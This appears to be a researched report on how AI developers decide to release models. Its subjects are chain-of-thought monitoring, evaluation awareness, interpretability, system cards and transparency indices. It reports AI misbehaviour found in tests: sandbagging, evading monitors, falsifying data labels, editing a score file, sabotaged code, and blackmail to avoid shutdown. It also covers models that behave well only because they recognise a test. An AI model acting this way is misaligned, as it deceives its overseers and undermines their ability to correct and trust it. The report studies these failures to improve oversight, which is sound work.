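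OpenAI also instructed Astra to misbehave and hide it. Astra was better at this than Sol, but in the sabotage tests, specialised monitors that saw its actions as well as its reasoning missed very little. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance in a test, was much harder to detect because a deliberate wrong answer looks the same as a genuine mistake. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably. This is a serious problem for release decisions because safety frameworks rely on capability tests to show when a model needs stronger safeguards.

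Astra showed no ability to hide long reasoning inside innocent text. The danger therefore lies mostly in tasks it can do without written reasoning, which is why the maths result matters. Under *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025), such a safety case requires that models cannot cause a catastrophe without written reasoning. Solving half of the competition problems that take about half an hour is a long way from causing a catastrophe, but the previous model reached that rate only on problems that take less than four minutes. AISI cautioned that Astra may have met some of the problems in training, which would inflate the result. AISI also did not test whether Astra could evade a monitor.

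OpenAI does not know why controllability rose. It is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning text, and quite confident that the new architecture is not responsible. Controllability rose during training, along with the ability to work without written reasoning. If OpenAI is right to rule out those two causes, a developer could avoid the best-known mistakes and still lose monitorability as its models improve.

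In defence of the release, OpenAI pointed out that most of the worrying results came from tests in which it had told Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks restrictions less often than Sol. The second point rests partly on the flags in the last row of the table, which OpenAI counted by judging the chain of thought, and Astra's contains less incriminating information. The improvement would not be real if the monitor's detection rate for Astra were less than 47% of its rate for Sol, because Astra's figure of 34 is 47% of Sol's 73. A drop that large seems unlikely, and Astra also did better in tests that looked only at its actions. Some of the improvement is probably real, but the flags alone can't show how much.

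OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. It has not said where that limit is. An outside critic writes in *Astra is hard to monitor* that chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably be unable to do its present job in a year.

### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers usually measure it by counting how often the model mentions a test in its chain of thought, so they miss cases where the model recognizes a test without mentioning it.

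In June 2026, Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, reported how several Chinese models performed on a version of an Anthropic test. The test puts a model in a fictional situation where its goals or continued operation are under threat. According to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests and adjust their*, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored 60%, Zhipu's GLM 5.1 39% and DeepSeek's V4 Pro 17%. Anthropic's own Claude 4.5 Opus scored nearly 80%, so high scores are not limited to Chinese models. Neo Research attributed DeepSeek's low score to weaker reasoning, so a low rate is not necessarily a good sign.

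It is less clear what the 60% measures. The Next Web describes it as the share of cases in which Kimi recognised the test and adjusted its responses. *Evaluating AI That Outgrows Our Tests*, the notice for a talk by Neo Research's co-founder Clement Neo, says only that the model showed awareness in 60% of test instances. The notice's description is safer to rely on, because a model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour.

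To see what such a rate could do to a passed test, suppose a model misbehaves in 4 of 1,000 runs, a reported rate of 0.4%. Suppose also that it recognised the test in 600 runs and behaved well in all of them for that reason. The 4 failures then come from the other 400 runs, where the rate is 1%. If the model recognises a share r of the tests, its failure rate when it suspects nothing can be up to

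1 / (1 − r)

times the reported rate. That is 2.5 times at 60% and 5 times at 80%.

A result with no failures also becomes weaker evidence. With no failures in 1,000 independent runs, a tester can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 0.3%. If only 400 of those runs count, the limit rises to about 0.75%. This assumes that the 400 runs are typical and that the model didn't recognise any of them as tests without saying so. But a model may be most likely to recognise the scenarios with the strongest incentives to misbehave, so the runs that count would mostly be the milder ones.

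Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, faced this problem with Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But across Apollo's tests at the second-highest reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's figure was 50.6%. Given how often Astra's reasoning mentioned an evaluation, and a testing period of three days, Apollo believed that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

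OpenAI tried to separate the two effects in its coding simulation. It left out the tasks in which either model's reasoning showed awareness of a test, and Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is evidence that test awareness does not explain the whole improvement, but OpenAI could exclude only the tasks in which a model wrote that awareness down.

Evaluation awareness can also make a bad result look less serious than it is. Astra often considered that AISI's hacking scenario might be a simulation, so its attacks may be weak evidence of what it would do to a real target. However, AISI noted that other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before acting out of bounds in real incidents. A developer should not dismiss misbehaviour just because the model thought it was in a test.

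More realistic tests help somewhat. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that better test software mostly stopped models from recognising the artificial environment, but when asked, the models could still reliably tell alignment tests from ordinary use because of the tasks themselves. OpenAI's coding simulation avoids invented tasks by replaying its employees' real work and having the new model take the last step. When a judging model had to pick the real version from a pair, it picked Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected for a perfect imitation.

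### Reading a model's internal activity

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model's activations mean. In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which describes a small set of internal patterns, called the J-space, that the company's Claude models use for silent reasoning.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the paper, explains how the researchers find, for every word in the model's vocabulary, the pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to use that word later. They then check which patterns are active and read off the corresponding words. When Claude has to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the pattern for "spider" becomes active, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. If the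 researchers replace it with the pattern for "ant", Claude answers 6 instead of 8, so the pattern is part of the computation and not just a by-product.

The most important result for release decisions comes from a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Sonnet 4.5 had never blackmailed anyone in this test. Patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were active before it had written anything. When the researchers switched off these and similar patterns and reran the test, the model threatened blackmail some of the time. This method goes further than counting how often a model mentions being tested, because it changes the model's recognition of the test and observes the effect on behaviour. The result is not conclusive, since removing the concept of fiction might disturb a model's judgement in other ways.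 Anthropic concludes only that recognition may partly explain the original good behaviour.

The method also detected misconduct. In a scenario from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model was supposed to improve a system but edited a score file instead, and the pattern for "manipulation" was active as it typed the false values. In a model that Anthropic's researchers had trained to write sabotaged code, patterns for "secretly" and "fraud" were active even on ordinary requests.

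Such findings can give a developer a good reason to hold a model back, but they are much weaker evidence that a model is safe to release. More than nine tenths of the model's internal activity lies outside the J-space, which has room for only a few dozen concepts at once. When the researchers deleted its contents, multi-step reasoning almost disappeared, but Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. A harmful habit that needs no deliberate reasoning could therefore leave no trace there. Claude can also change the J-space's contents when asked, though imperfectly, so a clean reading has some of the same weakness as a clean chain of thought.

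Anthropic itself calls the method "an imperfect tool". To use it to support a claim of safety, a developer would need to know how often it misses bad intentions that researchers neither planted nor already suspected. For now, the method is probably most useful before a release for checking other evidence. For instance, a developer could repeat a safety test that the model passed, this time with the model's suspicion that it is being tested switched off.

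### Pachocki's limit on capability

In his November 2026 essay for OpenAI, Pachocki predicts that the main ways of checking alignment will degrade further and that models will become still more aware of tests. In response, he proposes the shared limit based partly on perplexity.

Developers calculate perplexity on text that the model did not see in training. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it assigned to the N tokens that actually came next, then

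log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N.

A perfect predictor would score 0. On OpenAI's main test set, which consists of its internal code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, equivalent to a typical probability of 37% for the correct token. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, equivalent to 40%. Pachocki expects further surprising abilities at scores of 0.68 to 0.7, equivalent to about 50%.

He prefers perplexity to ordinary benchmarks because benchmarks go out of date. Tests that suited GPT-2 were useless by the time of GPT-4, whereas developers have tracked perplexity throughout. It also measures pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, when a model learns to predict text and develops abilities nobody planned. Under his proposal, an industry standard would set a perplexity score as a limit, along with a milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, that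 developers must reach before going on to the next limit. He also wants developers to agree on how to test such models, and how to challenge the safety cases for them, before anyone uses one.

Pachocki admits that perplexity has several weaknesses as a measure. Companies use different test data, and a score does not correspond to any task people care about. Nobody knows how low the score can go, because part of any text is unpredictable, and near that floor a small improvement may mean a large increase in ability. It also does not reflect anything that happens after pretraining, including chain-of-thought reasoning, which greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its score.

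The last weakness, and the most damaging for a limit, is that models can improve a lot without much change in their scores. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's published scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit slightly below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all the progress of that period, including the shift to reasoning models. It would also encourage companies to put more effort into later training, where improvements don't count toward the limit. Pachocki says the limit should also use other measurements, but he does not specify them.

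Mowshowitz also questions how much the falling score explains OpenAI's sudden success in mathematics, since many other things were improving at the same time. He reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits it had little held-out data. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* cites Google DeepMind researchers who say that a low score does not prove a model is accurate.

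Comparing scores between companies looks like the easier problem. Mint's *Explained* notes that scores are comparable when models use the same test data and divide text into tokens the same way. Microsoft has already reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, using OpenAI's data and tokens with permission. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested that other companies might have to report the score per byte of text, which does not depend on how a model divides the text.

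The milestone for understanding is harder to define than the limit on capability. Pachocki has proposed neither a first limit nor a date, and a company could call almost anything "a successor to CoT monitors". Korbak and colleagues had already noted in 2025 that nobody knew how much monitorability was enough for safety. They added that a monitor's accuracy alone would not settle the question, because the greatest risk may come from a model or a person trying to evade the monitor. Unless the industry agrees on a test in advance and someone other than the developer runs it, each company could declare the milestone reached when it wants to train its next model.

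## System cards: what they report and what they can support

Outsiders learn about a developer's tests mainly from its system card. System cards developed from a shorter document called a "model card". In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed that developers attach a model card of a page or two to every trained model. It would describe the model's purpose, how its makers had tested it, and how its accuracy differed between groups of people. One example card, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, listed separate error rates by sex and age.

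That design suited a model built for one task. Nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model in advance, and some of the worst may be ones its developer never intended. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a "system card" that also covered dangerous abilities and the safeguards around the model. Cards have grown a great deal since then. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long and has chapters on hacking, alignment and model welfare.

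### The card for Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and dated its system card the same day, so the public could not read the evidence until the model was on sale. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as performing at the level of Fable 5.1 on most work. Fable 5.1 is the same model as Mythos 5.1 with stricter safeguards, and only vetted users get direct access to Mythos. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 did at least as well as Mythos 5.1 on every hacking test in the card.

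Anthropic was therefore selling everyone a model that could hack about as well as one it reserved for vetted users, so it has to rely on safeguards instead of vetting to prevent misuse. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic also set its filters to block more than necessary for now, and found no evidence of a critical jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the safeguards. Another result in the card shows how much depends on these filters. When Anthropic removed its production safeguards and gave the model coding tools and a computer, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

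Anthropic distinguishes two levels of danger in biology and chemistry. A CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. A CB-2 model could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as CB-1 but not CB-2, and released it with the biological safeguards already used for Fable 5.1.

Opus 5.5 got the best score of any model so far on Anthropic's main behavioural test of alignment, which uses nearly two thousand simulated scenarios. It tried to get around its limits about 85% less often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1. But Exame's *Anthropic lança Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) also reports that Anthropic admits the model often seems to suspect it is being tested.

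Suppose a model always behaves well in a test it recognises. If Opus 5 never recognised these tests, Opus 5.5 would have to recognise 85% of them for recognition to explain the whole improvement. If Opus 5 recognised half, Opus 5.5 would have to recognise 92.5%. These rates are high but not absurd, given that an earlier Claude model showed awareness of being tested in nearly 80% of runs of a different test. Most likely some of the improvement is real. Anthropic left its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low", the same as for Mythos 5.1. That seems right, since the better score may partly reflect a model that more often suspects it is being tested.

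On AI research, Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 is still far from replacing its scientists and engineers, and that its internal measures don't show that AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. It adds that external testing by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, produced findings consistent with this. METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days and gave it five tasks, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

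METR asked whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. It did not set out to verify any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and it did not assess the model's alignment. The word "consistent" is therefore accurate, but a reader could easily mistake it for a certification, which METR did not give.

Precision matters because the threshold may be close. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Mowshowitz's commentary on a later card, cites a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The estimate concerns a newer internal model, so it does not contradict the card for Opus 5.5. But the range is too wide to say with much confidence whether the true figure is above or below 2.

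### From a test result to a release

For the CB-2 judgement, Anthropic asks teams of experts to work on a hard scientific problem with the model's help, and graders then assess their reports. One scenario involves bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. In the later card for Mythos 5.2, from which Mowshowitz quotes, the graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 8.4 working days for Opus 5.5 and 15 for Mythos 5.2.

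| Step | What Anthropic has published | Can a reader check it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose tasks that stand in for developing a new weapon | The kind of task | Partly. A specialist can judge how closely it resembles the threat. |
| 2. Run the test and grade the reports | An estimate of 8.4 working days without the model | No. The public version has biological safeguards, so outsiders cannot repeat the test. |
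| 3. Compare the model with Mythos 5.1 | The two differ only modestly and share several weaknesses | Partly. Readers can compare scores, but not the graders' impressions. |
| 4. Place the model below CB-2 | Reasons in words | Only the reasoning. No fixed score counts as CB-2. |
| 5. Add safeguards suited to CB-1 | The same biological safeguards as Fable 5.1 | Partly. Any user can see what the model refuses, but not how a determined attacker would fare. |
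| 6. Accept the remaining risk | The release itself | No. It depends on how much risk Anthropic thinks the benefits justify. |

The fourth step is the weakest. Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 was not a CB-2 model, but he wanted to know what number would have made it one. If neither 8.4 nor 15 working days is enough, a reader can't tell whether 30 would be.

Anthropic instead relies on the kind of mistakes the model makes. In its view, Opus 5.5 did not improve on several weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2 for Mythos 5.1, and these limit the model's ability to substitute for scarce experts. According to the Mythos 5.2 card, such weaknesses include citing literature that is only loosely relevant and overrating the novelty of small variations on existing work. No report in this exercise has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

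A weakness should count as a limit on a model's capability only if users can't work around it. Anthropic attributed Opus 5's limits in biology partly to its habits of checking its own work unproductively and over-engineering its solutions. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, replied that no sensible user would let a model idle for eight hours in an expensive 24-hour study, and that what matters is what a smart user can get out of it. He is right about idling, which anyone can notice and stop. His argument is weaker for poor scientific judgement, because a user who can reliably correct that is already close to being the expert the model is supposed to replace.

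Comparing Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1 in the third step saves work, but any mistake in the judgement of Mythos 5.1 carries over to the judgement of Opus 5.5. Anthropic held the earlier judgement "with some uncertainty". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 makes a similar argument about alignment risk, using Fable 5 as the reference point.

Small differences can also add up. After five successive improvements of 10% each, a model is 61% better than the original, although each card would report only a modest change. Some steps are larger. The estimate of 15 working days for Mythos 5.2 is 79% higher than the one for Opus 5.5. A fixed reference point would prevent this drift. Anthropic's thresholds have also moved. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updates to the thresholds for novel weapons and automated AI research among the changes since the previous report.

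Even a numerical range is not decisive if the developer can set the result aside. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could plan and run a covert influence campaign, using a "helpful-only" variant without the usual safeguards. The variant scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared to have become too easy and its targets were simulated people. Both reasons are fair, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the score, but the use of simulated targets would be an equally strong reason to doubt a reassuring result.

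### Which version the developer tested

A developer produces many versions of a model during training, and the right one to test depends on what the test is for. Tests of dangerous abilities should use a version that doesn't refuse, while tests of behaviour should use the version customers will get, with its safeguards on.

The system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is clear about which models were tested. Anthropic tested the final versions unless otherwise noted, and it specifies whether each test used Mythos, which shows the underlying abilities, or Fable, which shows what the public will encounter.

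Outside testers often need more than one version of a model. To evaluate OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version and access to the raw chain of thought. Testing a different version from the one released can also overstate the risk. Mowshowitz notes that METR tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2, and that this version was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released.

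A system card can also change after publication. Anthropic revised its card for Fable 5 to describe a different safeguard on AI development work, one that hands requests to an Opus model, and listed the edits. Without such a list, people who read different versions could cite the same card for different claims.

### Why length is a poor measure

People often compare cards by their number of pages. Mowshowitz's *GPT 5.5* called OpenAI's card for that model stingy next to the "giant doorstops" that Anthropic publishes. A longer card gives critics more to work with, but in the Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card, the evidence on chemical and biological weapons takes up 16 pages, while the chapter on the model's welfare takes up 27 and the one on general capabilities, mostly benchmark results, takes up 40. Cutting those two chapters would shorten the card by about a third without affecting its case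 about weapons. Adding a page that states which result would count as CB-2 would help a reader more than either chapter does.

Coverage is a better measure, but developers emphasise different subjects. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) reviewed the documentation of five leading models from 2025.

| Model | What stands out in its documentation |
|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 3 | Training data, architecture, sustainability and safety tests |
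| xAI's Grok 4.1 | Refusals, resistance to attack and dual-use risks |
| Meta's Llama 4 | Environmental footprint, safeguards and fine-tuning |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | The most extensive safety tests, with several outside organisations attacking the model |
| Anthropic's Claude 4.5 | The most detailed account of the whole system, including interpretability and attempts to cheat in training |

The same study examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face, most of them for far less prominent models, and recorded whether each card covered a subject in detail, only mentioned it, or left it out. More than 90% of the cards covered architecture, evaluation metrics and computing needs. About 65% addressed safety tests and 60% addressed bias, though often superficially. Only about 20% covered interpretability. The paper's summary that safety-critical categories often fall below 50% therefore understates coverage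 in most of the categories for which it gives figures.

The headings vary so much that comparing cards is hard even when the information is there. The 100 cards and the five leading models together had 947 different section names, 97 of them for information about how to use a model.

Mamirov and colleagues also built an automated scorecard. It searches the web for a model's public documentation, and three language models vote on how complete each part is. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3. The largest gap was in tests for deception, where the models together lost 148 of 200 possible points (74%). xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic reached about 80% overall, while most other providers fell below 60%.

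Such a scorecard measures whether a developer has written about a subject. A detailed account of a badly designed test gets full marks, and a developer could raise its score without learning anything new about its model. Low scores are more useful, because they show where there is nothing to evaluate.

### Scores that nobody else can reproduce

A published score is much more convincing if others can reproduce it. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 benchmark results for 5,816 models from 30 organisations. They found that 96.5% of the results were missing at least one of the settings needed to repeat them, such as the prompt wording, the maximum answer length or how much randomness the model used.

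Where developers and outside testers had reported on the same thing, the outside testers supplied 16.6% of the settings and the developers supplied none. The developers' results would be hard to repeat, and so would most of the outside testers' results.

For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had published results. Where organisations' results could be compared, more than half of the comparisons differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. Different prompts or tools can easily cause a gap of that size, so dishonesty is not the obvious explanation. The researchers also had to match model names before they could compare anything, because "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613" may refer to the same version of a model or to different ones. These were mostly ordinary public benchmarks. Dangerous-capability tests are even harder to cross-check, because developers have good reasons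 to keep the questions secret.

Reuel and colleagues' database excludes pilot runs and decisions made before a test, because these are seldom documented publicly. Unreported runs can make a safety claim misleading. Suppose a developer tries ten versions of a test, and each independently has a 20% chance of giving a reassuring result by luck. The chance of at least one such result is 89%, and a system card that reports only that result looks the same as one based on a single attempt. If developers registered their tests before running them, readers could tell the difference.

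### Do the results support the claims?

A system card can report a result fully without showing what it proves. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, examined reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. His main complaint was that the companies usually did not explain why their models' results, which often looked strong, indicated safety, especially for biological weapons and hacking. He also thought the companies failed to draw out their models' full abilities and published too little for outsiders to tell how serious this failure was.

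OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025, matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, and OpenAI noted that the fourth test was reaching its ceiling. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that the model was only on the cusp of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. That may well have been true, since answering expert questions is different from guiding a beginner through laboratory work. But OpenAI didn't say how it reached the conclusion or what result would have changed it.

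STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, addresses part of this problem. Under the standard, developers should explain how a test relates to a real threat, how they drew out the model's abilities, how people perform on the same test, and how they interpret the result. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent model reports with the standard and recommended greater transparency where reporting remained limited. STREAM is useful mainly because it makes missing explanations easy to spot, though it can't ensure that the explanations developers give are good.

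*Audit Cards* (2025) makes a related proposal for evaluators. Its survey of existing reports found that most omit the auditors' background, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model. METR's summary for Opus 5.5 does better, stating the length and kind of access, that METR was not paid, and that Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR signed off on it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. Readers should know that the developers had a say in the wording, though these terms don't make the findings wrong.

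Anthropic describes its system cards as analysing only some dimensions of risk. It sets out the fuller argument in separate risk reports, which it expects to publish every three to six months and which come closer to what Stein-Perlman asked for. The August report supports its "low" rating for misalignment with eight numbered claims, such as that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. It also lists ways the argument could fail, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

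Models come out faster than risk reports. Anthropic published three system cards within 60 days: one for Opus 5, one for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and one for Opus 5.5. So the rating for Opus 5.5 refers to an earlier argument, which Anthropic made mainly about Mythos 5 and another model it calls Model 2.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged the catastrophic risk from its models automating research to be very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this judgment, even though METR had also seen additional non-public material. The risk may still be very low, but the review shows that a long, structured argument can fail when an outsider with access checks it.

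Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI models that may be untrustworthy, makes a similar criticism of alignment assessments. It considers the tests for hidden abilities weak because models probably recognise them, testers may not draw out full performance, and a model could underperform on purpose. This criticism applies directly to Anthropic's claim about hidden abilities. METR is less critical and, by Redwood's account, broadly agrees with developers that current assessments are reliable, though it is less certain than they are.

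### How far a card should change a reader's mind

A reader of a good system card can reasonably believe that the developer ran the reported tests on the stated version of the model and got the reported results. Companies do make mistakes, but inventing a result would be risky because employees, outside testers and eventually customers could expose it. The claim that a model falls below a threshold deserves less confidence, because it also depends on the choice of test, the effort put into it and an informal judgement. Calling the release acceptable means deciding how much risk is worth taking, and a reader who trusts every number in the card can still disagree with that decision.

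Bad news in a system card is usually more informative than good news. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a model exceeds a dangerous threshold. If the model is below the threshold, the developer reports this correctly 95% of the time. If the model exceeds it, the developer reports this only half the time, because of weak tests and commercial pressure. A report that the model exceeds the threshold should then raise the reader's estimate from 10% to about 53%, while a report that it doesn't should lower the estimate only to about 6%.

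A card that places the model above the threshold then raises the reader's estimate of the probability that it is dangerous from 10% to about 53%. A card that places it below the threshold lowers the estimate only to about 5.5%, which is limited reassurance for a model that could do serious harm. If independent testing and a cut-off set in advance reduced the chance of missing a dangerous model from 50% to 10%, a below-threshold result would lower the estimate to about 1.2%.

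## How much developers disclose, and what silence shows

Developers differ widely in how much they publish about their models. The main attempt to measure this is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other US universities have produced since 2023. A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many uses. The index measures only transparency, so a company gets credit for disclosing information about its model whether that information is good or bad.

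### How the index works

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four indicators cover what goes into a model, such as training data, computing power and cost. Thirty cover the model itself, including its capabilities, its risks and how the company releases it. The other 36 cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules.

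Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Each company could then respond, and these exchanges raised scores by almost 10 points on average. A gap of five or ten points between two companies may therefore reflect how much time their staff spent responding.

Seven companies wrote their own reports for the 2025 edition. The researchers compiled reports on the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, from public documents. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the others, partly because they could publish new information in them. They may also have been more open to begin with.

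### The fall in 2025

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. In 2025 IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney each scored 14. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and the French company Mistral from 55 to 18.

These figures are not directly comparable. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) points out that the 2025 edition was the first to change the indicators. Only 9 of the 100 stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made the other 36 by revising, splitting or merging old ones. Several became stricter. For example, a company could once get a point for describing its model's capabilities in terms as broad as "text generation", but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for.

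The list of companies changed too. The average score of the nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions fell by only five or six points, about a third of the headline drop. Most of the rest comes from the change in the list. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5, and the 2024 leader, which scored 85, was no longer included.

Mistral's fall is hard to interpret for similar reasons. The company wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, and its flagship model changed from open weights to closed. Meta wrote its own report in both years, so its fall is better evidence of a change in the company. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and no list of prohibited behaviours like the one it had given for Llama 2.

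A decline in openness is clearest when a company withholds a fact it published the year before. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider, and the Israeli developer AI21 Labs said its training data contained 1.2 trillion tokens. Neither company disclosed the equivalent fact in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also reports that only 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%. But IBM gained 31 points, and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, gained 16. Several big developers became less open, though the drop from 58 to 40 exaggerates the change.

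### Are the most capable models the least transparent?

The 2026 AI Index, Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, claimed more broadly that the most capable models are now the least transparent. The Social Science Research Council's *Introducing the 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) describes them more cautiously as "among the least transparent".

The evidence for the claim concerns how companies build their models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing parameter counts, training data size and training time for several of their most resource-intensive models. Stanford HAI's survey reports that 80 of 95 notable models from 2025 were released without their training code. It also cites an openness index by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, in which the only models to earn any points for disclosing pretraining data were K2 Think and Olmo 3 32B Think, neither of which is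 a frontier model.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index can be used to test the claim subject by subject. The percentages below are the shares of available points earned on each subject in 2025.

| Company and model | Total score | How it acquired data | Computing power | Risks | Safeguards in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 95 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 46 | 25% | 0% | 60% | 80% |
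| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 41 | 33% | 11% | 20% | 40% |
| OpenAI, o3 | 35 | 8% | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 32 | 17% | 44% | 20% | 20% |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 31 | 33% | 22% | 20% | 0% |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 14 | 0% | 11% | 0% | 0% |

Claude 4, Gemini 2.5, o3 and Grok 3 were among the strongest models of spring 2025, and their developers averaged 34 points on the transparency index. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, whose models were much weaker, averaged 78, which supports the claim that more capable models come with less transparency. But the other six companies, whose models were also mostly weaker, averaged 27. Most of the leading developers therefore rank in the middle of the index by total score, not at the bottom.

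The claim that high capability goes with low transparency holds up well for what goes into a model. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each earned at most 3 of the 34 points in this area, and Wan and colleagues found that companies disclosed least about computing power for the models that probably used the most of it. The claim is wrong about risk disclosure at two of the leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. They, IBM and AI21 Labs were the only companies that tested their model's risks before release and published the results at launch.

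A developer can publish hundreds of pages on safety and still get a low score because only ten of the 100 indicators directly cover risks and the safeguards that a company trains into its model. A company that disclosed everything on these two subjects and nothing else would score 10 out of 100. Anthropic and OpenAI each earned seven of those ten points.

The index also awards the same point however much work a developer did to earn it. IBM's published risk evaluation consists of seven scores on one set of tests, such as 0.87 for deception and 0.81 for leaking personal data, and it earned the same point as Anthropic's long system card. A small model like IBM's may need no more testing than that, but the index does not adjust for how dangerous a model could be.

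An index of safety practices gives different results. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Anthropic first and gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The previous edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), found a substantial gap between the top three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) and the next group, which included xAI, Meta and DeepSeek, partly because the second group disclosed so little about its risk assessments.

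The AI Index claim is therefore accurate about how companies build the leading models but misleading if applied to safety reporting. Safety reporting usually matters more for a release decision, since a parameter count doesn't show whether a model can help someone make a weapon. Training data is a partial exception, because outsiders can't tell how much of a high score comes from memorization unless they know how much the training data overlapped with the test questions. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed that overlap.

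### Safety results from Chinese developers

In October 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis published a count of safety results from nine Chinese developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. The Indian Express reports that the firm reviewed 857 models from 2021 to 15 September 2026. It found model-specific safety results for 31 of them (3.6%), and only nine (1.1% of the total) had those results available by launch. It found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models.

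SemiAnalysis counted results on topics such as harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy and dangerous capabilities, but not general statements. For example, DeepSeek says in a public document that it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks, but the statement gives no result for any particular model.

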